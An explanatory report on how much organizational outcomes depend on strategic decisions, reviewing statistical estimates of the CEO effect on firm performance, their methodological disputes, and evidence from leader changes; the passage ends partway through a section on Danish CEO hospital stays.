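# How Much Organizational Outcomes Depend on the Quality of Strategic Decisions

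## What it means for an outcome to depend on a decision

Organizations make a small number of choices that commit them for years, such as which market to enter, which factory to build or which business to close. Researchers in strategic management, which studies why some organizations do better than others, have long disagreed about how much depends on making those choices well. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) describes a divide between those who think executives substantially shape how their companies perform and those who think inertia, inherited assets and pressure to resemble other companies leave executives little room to do so. Statistical attempts to settle the question go back to 1972, when Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor split the differences in company profits into parts attributable to the year, the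 industry, the company and the person in charge.

The practical question is how much an organization's results would change if its strategic choices became much better while its staff, products and competitors stayed the same. A board that hires an expensive chief executive, pays consultants or buys strategy advice from an AI system is betting that the organization's results would change a lot.

### Decisions, quality and luck

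In this report, a strategic decision is a choice that is hard to reverse and shapes many later choices. Entering a foreign market fits this definition, but a seasonal discount does not, even if a lot of money is at stake. Researchers define the term slightly differently. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, classify decisions by their interdependence rather than their importance. They consider interdependence with the organization's other current decisions, the decisions of rivals and other outsiders, and future decisions. Van den Steen (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that optimally guides the rest.

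Whether managers call a decision strategic is a poor guide to whether it meets such a definition. The *Special Issue Introduction* (2018) by Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger summarizes a taxonomy by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that includes "hyped" decisions, which managers call strategic though they are not, and "hidden" ones, which are strategic though nobody calls them that. An organization that improves only the choices on its board's agenda will miss the hidden ones.

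Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decider could have known at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards, such as profit, survival, patients' death rates or matches won. People often confuse the two. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a company that judges a hiring decision by how the new employee performs and ignores how carefully it chose. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the results. The students knew they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of those experiments with 692 online participants, compared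 with 20 in the original.

Luck also makes decision quality hard to judge from results, even for an observer without that bias. Suppose careful analysis picks a market with a 60 percent chance of success, and careless analysis picks one with a 50 percent chance. If one company tries each market once, the careful company does better 30 percent of the time, worse 20 percent of the time, and the same otherwise. A researcher using a conventional significance test would need the results of nearly 400 decisions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No organization makes that many strategic decisions, so the evidence has to come from many organizations.

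In *Defining Decision Quality*, the Decision Education Foundation says that better decisions lead to better outcomes on average, though never with certainty. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the claim is true whether the average gain is huge or tiny, and people disagree about the size of that gain.

### The chain from advice to result

Advice affects an outcome less directly than a decision does. To improve the outcome, the advice must be better than what the organization would have done anyway, the people in charge must accept it, and the organization must carry it out. People outside the organization must then respond as hoped, with customers buying and rivals neither copying the move nor retaliating.

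The probabilities of these links multiply. Suppose an advisor's recommendation beats the organization's own plan 40 percent of the time and matches it otherwise. If leaders accept half of the better recommendations, and their organizations properly carry out half of those, the improvement takes effect one time in ten. Doubling how often the advisor has a better recommendation would raise that to one in five, and so would getting leaders to accept every better recommendation from the same advisor. Even a decision that is carried out properly may not produce the intended outcome. The consultancy SDG acknowledges in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* that distant events can foil a good decision.

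Researchers have studied different parts of this chain, using randomized trials and natural experiments among other designs. In a randomized trial, researchers assign a treatment at random so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. A natural experiment is an event outside the organization's control, such as a leader's sudden death, that works roughly like random assignment.

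| Kind of study | What differs between the cases | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical attribution of performance to chief executives | The person in charge, across many companies | Everything a leader does, through to the result, with no link measured separately |
| Leader changes, including natural experiments | The person in charge, before and after | The same, with better protection against coincidence |
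| Surveys of management practices (routines for monitoring work, setting targets and handling staff) | The routines | Mostly carrying out, and the result |
| Randomized trials of consulting | An offer of advice | All four links together |
| Randomized trials of decision training | How people reach their own decisions | Decision quality, carrying out and the result; there is no advisor to accept |
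| Trials of AI advice in working businesses | Access to an AI advisor | All four links together |
| Tests of AI on written cases or simulations | The advisor | Whether the advice is right |

If a trial of the whole chain finds no effect, researchers can't tell which link failed unless they also recorded who took the advice and what they did with it. A high score on written cases is evidence about only one link, and the other three could still reduce its value to almost nothing.

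### Context, leader and chance

Studies that compare leaders rest on a simple model, in which an organization's performance in a given year is a sum:

performance = overall average + context + leader + chance

Context covers the state of the economy that year, the industry, and the organization's lasting strengths. The leader term is how far results run above or below what the context predicts while a particular person is in charge. Chance is whatever remains. *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?* (Vanneste, 2017) uses an equation of the same form for the separate businesses inside companies, with terms for year, industry, parent corporation, individual business and error.

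Variance and standard deviation both measure how much performance differs among organizations. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which puts it in the original units, such as dollars or percentage points. If the terms in a model of performance vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance, and each term's fraction of that total is its variance share. The CEO effect is the variance share of individual chief executives after accounting for year, industry and firm.

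A variance share is easy to mistake for an effect size, which is how much the outcome changes when one thing changes and the rest stays fixed. The two are related by a square root. If leaders account for a share *s* of the variance, then the variance of the leader term is *s* times the variance of performance, and taking roots on both sides gives

standard deviation of the leader term = √*s* × standard deviation of performance

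If differences among leaders account for a share *s* of the variance in performance, replacing an average leader with one who is a standard deviation better, roughly the best of every six, moves performance by √*s* standard deviations. That is 0.1 standard deviations for a share of 1 percent, 0.2 for 4 percent, and 0.5 for 25 percent.

Even if leaders account for only 4 percent of the variance in company returns, a better leader can be worth a lot of money. Suppose return on assets (yearly profit as a percentage of what a company owns) averages 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A leader one standard deviation better than average then adds 2 points a year. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $20 million on top of a normal profit of $50 million. Yet this company would have a higher return than a randomly chosen company under an average leader in only about 56 years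 out of 100. Both descriptions are correct, but people on opposite sides of the argument about leadership tend to quote only one of them. The dollar value also depends on how widely returns vary. If the standard deviation were 3 points and the share were still 4 percent, the better leader would add 0.6 points.

Squaring also exaggerates the gaps between factors. Vanneste pooled 18 samples from 16 studies and reported the results as both variance shares and standard deviations. The variance shares were 0.08 for industry, 0.14 for the parent corporation and 0.36 for the individual business, which makes the business look more than four times as important as the industry. The standard deviations were 0.28, 0.36 and 0.59, which makes it look about twice as important. Brush and Bromiley (1997), in *What does a small corporate effect mean?*, had already shown by simulation that variance components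 can be an "extremely nonlinear indicator of importance". They were responding to a well-known finding that parent corporations explain almost none of the differences in profit between businesses, which some scholars had read as proof that corporate strategy is a waste of time.

### Small shares and repeated decisions

Differences in skill between major-league batters explain about a third of one percent of the variance in whether a single at-bat produces a hit, according to Abelson's *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985). He calculated this from a mean batting average of .270 and a standard deviation of .025. The median guess among 61 psychologists and graduate students at Yale was 25 percent. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a political example in *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me* (2024). Of two equally large states, one votes 55 to 45 for the Democrats and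 the other 55 to 45 for the Republicans. Knowing which state a voter lives in explains only 1 percent of the variance in individual votes, though the two states elect opposite parties.

Abelson's answer was that skill accumulates. If his numbers are extended to a season of 500 at-bats, chance mostly averages out and skill accounts for about 60 percent of the variance in players' batting averages, almost two hundred times its share for a single at-bat. The share rises only because there is less chance variation over a season. The effect of skill is the same, since a batter one standard deviation better still gets 25 more hits per thousand at-bats.

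Chance averages out much less over a chief executive's strategic decisions than over a batter's season, because the executive may choose a market only once or twice in a career at the firm. It does average out across an investor's hundred companies or an advisor's thousands of clients. A small improvement in decision quality can therefore be almost invisible to each client and still be worth a good deal across all of them.

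### When the square root misleads

The conversion requires a true variance share, but many published figures are cruder estimates. The most common method adds up squared differences between group averages without correcting for the number of groups. Vanneste simulated data in which industry, business and chance each accounted for a third of the variance. With two businesses per industry, the method attributed 51 percent of the variance to industry and 19 percent to business. Changing only the shape of the sample, to 167 businesses per industry, shifted those figures to 33 and 38 percent. Published CEO effects, which generally fall between 10 and 20 percent according to Hambrick and Quigley's summary, mostly come from this family of methods, so any such distortion carries over to their square roots.

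The model also assumes that the effects of leader and context add together. Geneticists use the same arithmetic to divide differences in a trait between genes and environment, and they have argued for decades about what happens when this assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* lists the extra terms a fuller equation needs, including one for genes that act differently in different environments and one for genes and environments that are correlated. Both have counterparts in companies. A leader may be superb in a crisis and mediocre in a calm market. Strong companies may also attract strong leaders, in which case no formula can divide the credit without an assumption about who deserves it. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that analysis of variance cannot show how much genes contribute to a trait. Natural experiments are attractive for studying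 leaders largely because they break the link between a company's condition and the arrival of a new leader.

### Two blind spots

Even a perfectly estimated variance share misses any decision that all leaders make alike. Suppose every company in an industry keeps a division that costs it 3 points of return a year. Because all the leaders make the same mistake, it adds nothing to the variance. Yet a leader who closed the division would gain 3 points, more than the gain from the better leader in the example above. The variance share also misses choices that everyone gets right. If every large retailer accepts payment cards, that decision explains none of the differences in their profits, even though a chain that refused cards would soon lose substantial profit.

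Bowman and Helfat (2001), in *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?*, make this point about parent corporations: a negligible share of variance suggests that corporations do not differ in their influence on profit, but every one of them could still have a large influence. The same problem arises in epidemiology. If everybody in a population smoked a pack a day, comparing the sick with the healthy would make lung cancer look like a matter of inherited susceptibility. A variance share thus describes the spread among the people who hold the jobs now. It does not limit what choices outside that range could do, including those of an AI advisor better than any of them. This does not show that large shared mistakes are common, but a variance study could not detect them if they were.

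The CEO effect also includes much more than the results of strategic decisions. Hambrick and Quigley note that chief executives shape the company's structure, senior hiring, incentives, how it measures its own performance, and the energy of its people. Chief executives also bargain with suppliers, unions and regulators. As Bowman and Helfat point out, the CEO effect even includes anything else that coincides with a chief executive's tenure, whether or not the chief executive contributed to it.

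Strategic decisions can contribute more to outcomes than the CEO effect indicates, because some of their contribution is counted under other headings. Bowman and Helfat use Disney as an illustration. Suppose the company's cartoon characters greatly improve its theme parks but only slightly improve its films. The analysis credits the parent corporation with the average improvement and the theme parks with their extra gain, even though using the characters throughout the company was a corporate strategy. Hambrick and Quigley note that when the effects of a chief executive's actions outlast the tenure, as when the executive builds a brand or a technology pipeline, the usual method counts the later benefits toward the company's long-run average, which shrinks that executive's apparent effect. Strategic decisions are by definition hard to undo, so they are the most likely to lose credit this way.

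Estimating the value of strategic judgment from a CEO effect therefore also requires the fraction of the leader term that comes from strategic decisions, which variance studies do not estimate. If half of the leader term came from strategic decisions, and that half were independent of the rest, the 4 percent share would become 2 percent. Strategic judgment one standard deviation better would then be worth about 0.14 standard deviations of performance, or 1.4 points of return in the example.

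## How much of firm performance is statistically attributed to chief executives

Researchers estimate a CEO effect from a panel, a table with one row for each company in each year. In their 1972 study, Lieberson and O'Connor followed 167 large American corporations in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. They measured profit as a percentage of sales, while most later studies use return on assets.

### Dividing up the variance

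The oldest and most common procedure is sequential analysis of variance, or ANOVA. The researcher predicts the profit in every row several times, with more information each time:

1. Predict the overall average for every row. The squared errors add up to the total variation.
2. Give each calendar year its own average. The errors shrink a little because profits rise and fall with the economy. The fraction of the total variation that disappears is the year effect.
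3. Add an average for each industry. The further reduction is the industry effect.
4. Add an average for each company, which gives the firm effect.
5. Add an average for each chief executive. The last reduction is the CEO effect, and any error still left is unexplained.

Statisticians call the explained fraction R-squared, so the CEO effect is the rise in R-squared at the final step.

Hambrick and Quigley describe an imaginary company that has three chief executives in 20 years. The first earns a 4 percent return for 5 years, her successor earns 8 percent for 10 years, and the last earns 4 percent for 5 years. The company's average return is 6 percent, so using that average to predict each year's return is wrong by 2 points every year. Using each chief executive's own average makes every prediction exact, and all of the improvement is counted as the CEO effect.

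Lieberson and O'Connor estimated a CEO effect of 14.5 percent but did not settle on whether that was large. As Hambrick and Quigley point out, they wrote in one place that leadership "does matter" and in another that an emphasis on it may hide "far more powerful environmental influences". Other strategy researchers used the same kind of analysis, without chief executives, to argue about whether a company's industry or its own qualities matter more. The best-known papers in that debate are by Richard Rumelt (1991) and by Anita McGahan and Michael Porter (1997). In Vanneste's pooled estimates, the individual business accounted for a much larger share than the industry.

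Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick's 2007 study of 108 American companies is typical of the later CEO studies. According to Quigley and Graffin's *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2017), Crossland and Hambrick attributed 13.4 percent of the variance in return on assets to the CEO, 19.1 percent to the firm, 11.8 percent to the industry and 3.6 percent to the year, with 47.9 percent unexplained. These shares add up to 95.8 percent because Crossland and Hambrick entered all the factors at once and left out variation that more than one factor could explain.

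When Crossland and Hambrick applied a different technique, maximum likelihood estimation, to the same companies, CEOs and profits, they estimated the CEO effect at 30.4 percent. Hambrick and Quigley suspect that this figure is inflated, partly because the technique assumes a random sample and these companies were chosen to match a German sample. Most of the argument about chief executives since then has been about such choices of method.

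### Who gets the credit for a strong company

The order in which factors enter the analysis has a large effect on the estimate. Quigley and Graffin built a panel of 1,399 American companies and 3,627 chief executives from 1993 to 2012, covering 20,348 company-years. The CEO effect was 18.0 percent when they entered the chief executives last, as researchers usually do, and 52.8 percent when they entered them first.

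This is because hardly any chief executive runs more than one company, so once a model includes an average for each person, adding the company or the industry explains little more. In the usual order, the industry, firm and CEO effects in this panel were 9.3, 25.8 and 18.0 percent. They add up to 53.1 percent, almost the same as the CEO effect when chief executives are entered first. The order only determines whether lasting differences between companies are attributed to the chief executive or to the firm and industry.

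Entering the chief executives last gives that credit to the company. Hambrick and Quigley defend the practice by arguing that a leader influences the context less than the context influences the leader. This is reasonable for someone who takes over a railway, but less so for a founder who picked the industry and built the company. The practice also makes a company with a long run of excellent chief executives look like one that is excellent for some other reason.

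### A CEO effect in random numbers

In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza ran a placebo test of the method, using data in which chief executives could have no effect. He kept the real companies, industries, years and tenures, but replaced every profit figure with a random number from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the real profits. Across 100 sets of random numbers, the average CEO effect was 13.3 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for the real profits.

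Fitza concluded that only the excess over the random result, which he put at between 3.9 and 5.0 percent, could clearly be credited to chief executives. Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade magazine, wrote that his study showed chance could account for over 70 percent of the CEO effect in past studies.

Random numbers produce a CEO effect because the average of a few random numbers rarely equals the overall average. If profits are dice rolls and a chief executive serves for four years, the four rolls will probably average somewhat more or less than 3.5, and the model will attribute the difference to that person. The size of this spurious effect depends only on the shape of the panel. In pure noise, each additional average in the model explains, on average, one part in *n* − 1 of the variance, where *n* is the number of rows. Quigley and Graffin's panel has 3,627 chief executives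 in 1,399 companies, so the last step adds 2,228 averages. Dividing by *n* − 1, which is 20,347, gives 11.0 percent, exactly the CEO effect they found when they repeated Fitza's test. Their figure is lower than his because they left out chief executives who served only one year. With those included, it was about 13.0 percent.

However, subtracting the random result from the real one removes too much. Fitza's random data are all noise, and the CEO averages absorb 11 to 13 percent of the total variance. Real profits also vary for reasons the model captures correctly, such as industry. Noise makes up only about half of the variance in Quigley and Graffin's data, so the CEO averages can absorb only about half as much noise, or roughly 6 of the 18 points attributed to CEOs.

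Adjusted R-squared, a standard correction, does this calculation properly. With *n* rows and *k* fitted averages,

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

The last fraction is about 1.22 in this panel. The correction lowers the full model's R-squared from 55.6 to 46.0 percent on real profits and from 18.0 percent to zero on random numbers. It lowers the CEO effect from 18.0 to 13.0 percent on real profits and from 11.0 percent to zero on random numbers. Quigley and Graffin are right on this point, but their correction also weakens their own side's case, since it implies that the older ANOVA studies overstated the CEO effect.

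They prefer multilevel modeling, which treats each chief executive's contribution as a draw from a bell curve. It estimates the width of that curve by comparing how much average profits differ between tenures with how much they would differ just because profits fluctuate within a tenure. The CEO effect was 21.8 percent with real profits and 0.1 percent with random numbers.

The gap between 13.0 and 21.8 percent mostly comes from how the two techniques treat the company's average. The panel has about 2.6 chief executives per company. With so few, their strengths and weaknesses do not cancel out, and the company's average includes some of what they contributed. If they are independent draws, the average absorbs about 1/2.6, or 39 percent, of the variance among them. The remaining 61 percent of 21.8 is about 13, close to the adjusted ANOVA figure. The two estimates are therefore consistent,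 provided that strong companies do not systematically attract strong leaders.

### Luck that lasts

Fitza's random numbers were independent of one another, so a good year did not make the next one more likely to be good. Luck in business often lasts longer than a year. A fire at a competitor's factory, or the discovery that a drug treats a second disease, can raise profits for years.

Luck that persists across years is much harder to distinguish from good leadership. If half of each year's luck carries over into the next, average luck over a five-year tenure has about 45 percent of the variance of a single year's luck, compared with 20 percent if the years were independent. A multilevel model that assumes independent years attributes the excess variance to the CEO.

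Fitza (2017) replied to Quigley and Graffin in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, arguing that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever technique a researcher uses. Quigley and Graffin had already conceded that their analysis did not rule out luck that coincides with a chief executive's tenure. They gave the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall over faulty ignition switches when she became chief executive of General Motors. Another new chief executive might benefit from a product that a predecessor developed.

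They also argued that such events probably cancel out over a large number of chief executives, since bad luck makes some excellent leaders look ordinary and good luck makes some ordinary ones look excellent. This is true of the average but not of the variance. If luck is independent of leadership, the variance of results across tenures is the variance due to leaders plus the variance due to luck. Luck therefore widens the overall spread, even though it moves some individuals toward the middle. Because the CEO effect measures spread, a multilevel estimate that ignores lasting luck is probably too high.

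### What a leader inherits

Other researchers think the usual estimates are far too low. Hambrick and Quigley object to comparing each chief executive with the company's average over the whole panel, because that average includes the executive's own results and those of any successors. In the imaginary company with returns of 4, 8 and 4 percent, the successful chief executive doubled the return she inherited. But she beat the 20-year average by only 2 points, because her own ten years had raised it to 6 percent.

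Their alternative, "CEO in context", replaces the averages with measures of the conditions each chief executive inherited and faced. For the industry, it uses that year's return for all the other companies in it. For the company, it uses the average return in the two years before the chief executive started and the company's stock market valuation relative to its industry just before the appointment. In a sample of 830 chief executives at 315 large American companies, the CEO effect was 38.5 percent with this technique, compared with 16.3 percent with sequential ANOVA and 20.4 percent with a multilevel model.

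A chief executive's ranking can depend heavily on the statistical method. Lou Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, when it was losing money, and led its recovery. His successor, Sam Palmisano, took over a healthy company and earned even higher returns. Gerstner's returns were low compared with IBM's average over the whole period, so ANOVA ranks him in the bottom quarter of chief executives in the sample, while the CEO in context method ranks him in the top tenth.

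Hambrick and Quigley also ran a simulation in which they added 5 points to the annual returns of 30 randomly chosen successful chief executives. Their CEO in context technique recovered the full 5 points, while the multilevel model recovered 2.8 on average. This shows that their technique detects real effects, but not whether it also finds effects that don't exist. There are two reasons to worry that it does.

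The technique fits 830 separate averages to 4,866 company-years, so by the arithmetic above it would attribute about 17 percent of the variance in pure noise to chief executives. It also describes each company with only two or three numbers from just before an appointment, so any lasting strength those numbers miss, such as a patent or a dominant position in a small market, counts as the chief executive's contribution. In the same sample, the firm effect fell from 29.8 percent with ANOVA to 12.1 percent with CEO in context, while the CEO effect rose by a similar amount.

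Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, replicated the original study with 33,996 company-years, about seven times as many. They also found a large CEO effect, though smaller than the original estimate. It was about a third of the variance in return on assets after they adjusted for the number of variables, which lowered it markedly. The effect tended to be smaller in larger companies and for chief executives with longer tenures. The tenure pattern would be expected if the effect included lasting luck, since luck has more time to average out over a longer tenure. But it could also arise because a company changes a good deal over 15 years, so a single average describes such a long tenure poorly.

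In *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) argue that the recent findings of a much larger CEO effect are spurious, but that Fitza went too far in calling the effect almost indistinguishable from chance. They use a multilevel model that includes autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's results to resemble the previous year's. The model lets a company's performance drift without attributing the drift to the CEO, while still comparing CEOs with a changing context.

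That model comes closest to addressing the objections from both sides. If those objections are right, the CEO effect in large American companies is probably above the roughly 4 percent that Fitza estimated in 2014 and below the one-third that Keller and colleagues found. The multilevel estimate of about 22 percent is probably somewhat high because it doesn't account for lasting luck.

Estimates of the CEO effect also depend on how long a chief executive's decisions are assumed to take to show up in profits. When Quigley and Graffin credited each chief executive with results one year later, the effect rose slightly, but with a lag of two or three years it fell substantially. This drop does not necessarily mean that slow-acting strategic decisions contribute little. Their panel has fewer than six years of data per chief executive, so a three-year lag credits many of them largely with what their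 successors did.

### Predicting years the model has not seen

All of the estimates so far measure how well a model fits the data used to build it. A stricter test is to fit the model to part of the data and check how well it predicts the rest. A model that has only been fitted to luck will predict badly, because luck will be different in the rest of the data.

Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, measured the CEO effect using data on 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. They defined the effect as the gain in a model's accuracy on unseen data from adding information about the chief executive to information about the company. Their main technique was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and they checked the result with close to 100 other models and specifications. Adding information about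 the chief executive made no substantive difference to the predictions.

This is strong evidence that the usual estimates are a poor guide to what a board could have predicted, but weaker evidence that chief executives do not matter. The data contain only 1.4 chief executives per company, so most of the companies seem to have had just one. When the same person is in charge throughout, the company's own data already reflect that person's contribution, and adding the name brings little new information. A leader can also have a large effect that nobody could have predicted from the available facts about them.

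Later work suggests that part of the problem was the kind of information used. *Contextualized CEO Effect* converted written biographies of chief executives and descriptions of their companies into numbers and trained neural networks on them. Adding the text raised out-of-sample R-squared by 3.54 percentage points, even after controlling for standard measures of a chief executive's ability. The gain was larger in periods of economic uncertainty and in heavily regulated industries. Because the text describes the company as well as the person, some of the gain may not be due to the chief executive. Still, predicting a few percent of the variance is useful, as the conversion into profit below shows.

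### Where and when the share is larger

If the CEO effect were only a statistical artifact, it would depend on the structure of the panel data and not on how much freedom chief executives have. Researchers have therefore compared settings where that freedom differs. Lieberson and O'Connor found a much larger effect in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and Crossland and Hambrick found a much larger one in the United States than in Japan.

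Hambrick and Quigley sorted 32 industries by how much discretion managers have, which they estimated from expert opinion and industry characteristics. With their CEO in context technique, the CEO effect was 28.3 percent in low-discretion industries, 35.0 percent in medium ones and 42.4 percent in high ones. With the older techniques, the effect was smallest in the medium group. Hambrick and Quigley take the steady increase as evidence for their technique, but the argument is partly circular because they judge the techniques by assuming that the theory of discretion is correct. With all three techniques, the effect was larger in high-discretion industries than in low-discretion ones.

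The CEO effect also seems to depend on ownership. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, compared 1,501 large private companies in Sweden with 178 listed ones and found a substantially larger effect in the private companies. The result held when they matched companies by industry, profitability and size. They stress that a larger effect means results differ more from one chief executive to another, for better or worse, not that the chief executives are better.

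The CEO effect also appears to have grown. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, assembled 60 years of data on 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives, which required searching old newspapers to find out who was really in charge before the title "chief executive officer" became common. They split the data into three 20-year periods:

| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
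|---|---|---|---|
| CEO effect on return on assets, ANOVA | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| CEO effect on return on assets, multilevel model | 13.8% | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Industry effect, ANOVA | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Firm effect, ANOVA | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Unexplained, ANOVA | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |
| Standard deviation of return on assets, in points | 3.7 | 6.1 | 11.6 |

Quigley and Hambrick suggest that investor pressure pushed chief executives into bolder moves, that competition sped up, and that executives had more options, such as new foreign markets and outsourcing. They did not test these explanations. Part of the rise in the ANOVA figures is probably an artifact, because the unexplained share doubled and CEO averages include some of it. The multilevel figures do not have this flaw and also rose, though that rise could partly reflect an increase in lasting luck.

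The CEO share of variance understates how much the CEO effect grew in points of return, because returns varied about three times as much at the end of the period as at the beginning. Multiplying the square root of the multilevel share by the standard deviation of returns gives the extra return on assets associated with a chief executive one standard deviation better than average. That figure roughly quadrupled, from about 1.4 percentage points in the 1950s and 1960s to about 5.5 after 1990, while the share less than doubled.

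The CEO effect also changes during shorter shocks. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, studied more than 23,000 company-years of American data from 2003 to 2017. The CEO effect on accounting profits fell during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and then recovered, while the effect on a measure based on stock prices moved in the opposite direction. Chinese companies showed a similar pattern. Kleindienst and colleagues attribute the fall in the effect on profits to a lack of money, because a chief executive who needs all the company's cash to keep it running has few choices left to make well or badly. In line with this explanation, the fall was steeper among companies that had fewer financial resources before the crisis.

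### In points of profit

Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model attributes 13.72 of the total variance of 62.83 in return on assets to chief executives, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. If the effect is causal, replacing an average chief executive with one who is a standard deviation better would add 3.7 points of return on assets a year. The average return in the panel was about 4.6 percent, so a company earning that would earn 8.3 percent with the better leader and 0.9 percent with one a standard deviation worse than average.

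If the true CEO effect is only 4 percent, the variance due to chief executives is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, still about a third of the average profit. For a company with $1 billion in assets, the better chief executive is then worth $16 million a year, compared with $37 million under the multilevel estimate.

The table applies the same conversion to the main estimates in the dispute. It uses the spread of returns in Quigley and Graffin's panel for every estimate, although the last comes from different data.

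| Estimate | CEO effect | Gain from a leader one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Real result minus random-number result, 2014 | 3.9% | 1.6 points |
| Sequential ANOVA with adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 2.9 points |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 3.7 points |
| CEO in context, adjusted | about 33% | about 4.6 points |

The highest CEO effect in the table is more than eight times the lowest, but the corresponding profit gains from a much better chief executive differ only by a factor of three. Such an executive would raise the average company's profit by a third if chief executives explain 4 percent of the variation in performance, and by four-fifths if they explain 22 percent. Either gain would easily justify a careful search.

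These figures cover a chief executive's whole job. If strategic decisions account for half of the variance among leaders, as assumed earlier, strategic judgment one standard deviation better would add about 2.6 points under the multilevel estimate and 1.1 points under the 4 percent estimate.

The figures also exclude extreme years. Like Fitza, Quigley and Graffin dropped the company-years with the highest and lowest 1 percent of returns. This reduced the standard deviation of return on assets from 13.7 to 7.6 points, so the 2 percent of the data they dropped had accounted for more than two-thirds of the variance. Dropping these years is a sensible way to keep a few extreme results from dominating an average. But a disastrous acquisition or a very successful product is likely to show up in those years, so the conversion may miss some of the most consequential strategic decisions, along with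 a good deal of luck and odd accounting.

The greatest uncertainty is whether the effect is causal, because boards do not appoint chief executives at random. They often replace one after a few bad years, and if those years were partly bad luck, profits will tend to recover whoever takes over. This bias is a particular problem for *CEO in context*, which compares the new leader's results with the two years before the appointment. Other boards hire a well-known executive when the company is already about to do well, so its later success looks like the new leader's work. More years of data would not solve this problem, because the timing of appointments would be just as misleading.

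## What happens to organizations when their leaders change

Changes of leader are imperfect evidence of how much leaders affect results. Staff, products and competitors mostly stay the same, but many of the changes are dismissals, which often follow bad years. According to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2026), 39.8 percent of chief executive departures in 2025 from companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, were forced. In 2017 the figure was 18.7 percent.

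Suppose a company normally earns 8 percent on its assets but earns 2 percent in a bad year. If 40 percent of any shortfall carries over into the next year, the company will earn on average 5.6 percent a year later and 7 percent the year after that, with the same chief executive. A board that dismisses the chief executive after the bad year will see returns rise by 5 points within two years, even if the successor is no better. That is more than the 3.7 points estimated in the multilevel model for a chief executive one standard deviation better than average.

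Real dismissals in football follow the same pattern. Jan van Ours and Martin van Tuijl, in *In-Season Head-Coach Dismissals and the Performance of Professional Football Teams* (2016), found that Dutch teams did better after dismissing a coach in mid-season, but that teams that kept their coach after a similar slump improved about as much.

The ideal test would move chief executives between companies at random and check whether the good ones raise earnings wherever they go. Diamond (2026) points out in *Do CEOs actually matter?* that even these random moves would change little if companies quickly weed out poor leaders and great ones are very rare, because nearly everyone in the job would be about equally competent.

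### Managers who change companies

Chief executives also move between companies by choice, and *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) used those moves. If a manager works for two companies, and each company also has years under other managers, a statistical model can estimate separate averages for the companies and the manager. The sample covers about 600 American companies from 1969 to 1999 and just over 500 executives, each of whom spent at least three years at each of their companies. Only 117 of the executives moved from one chief executive job to another. The rest included finance chiefs and heads of divisions.

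Adding managers to a model that already included the companies' own characteristics raised adjusted R-squared by more than 4 percentage points on average. Managers mattered most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends, cost cutting and interest coverage (how comfortably profits cover the interest on debt). Acquisitions and diversification are strategic decisions by almost any definition, and companies tended to perform below their usual level under managers who did little of either.

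Bertrand and Schoar recognized the main difficulty. If a board has already decided to grow by acquisition, it may hire an executive known for acquisitions, and the model will then attribute the board's strategy to the executive.

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compares leaders' departures that the board did not cause, such as deaths, with other departures. After departures outside the board's control, company policies changed no more than they usually do. After the others, policies changed an unusual amount, especially where the company probably had a deeper pool of candidates. The simplest explanation is that boards decide on a new direction and then look for someone to take it, so much of the strategic decision comes before the hire. The choice of person may still matter, because a board with more candidates can find one who suits the new direction better.

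Two attempts to repeat Bertrand and Schoar's analysis also cast doubt on it. According to *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023), Fee and colleagues could not reproduce the result in a larger sample. *Revisiting managerial "style"* reports weaker effects than the original study. It also includes a placebo test that randomly reassigns managers' periods at their companies. The random assignments explained about as much as the real ones, similar to the CEO effect that Fitza found with random profits.

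There is now little reason to believe that executives carry a measurable strategic style from one job to the next. Who leads a company may still matter, because most of these tests concern policies such as debt and research spending, and one leader could run a company much better than another while keeping those policies the same.

### Chief executives in hospital

In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) avoided the problem of who replaces whom by studying chief executives' absences. They combined the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012 with a national register that records the length and diagnosis of each hospital stay. This let them compare a company's profits in years when its chief executive was in hospital with its profits in other years under the same chief executive.

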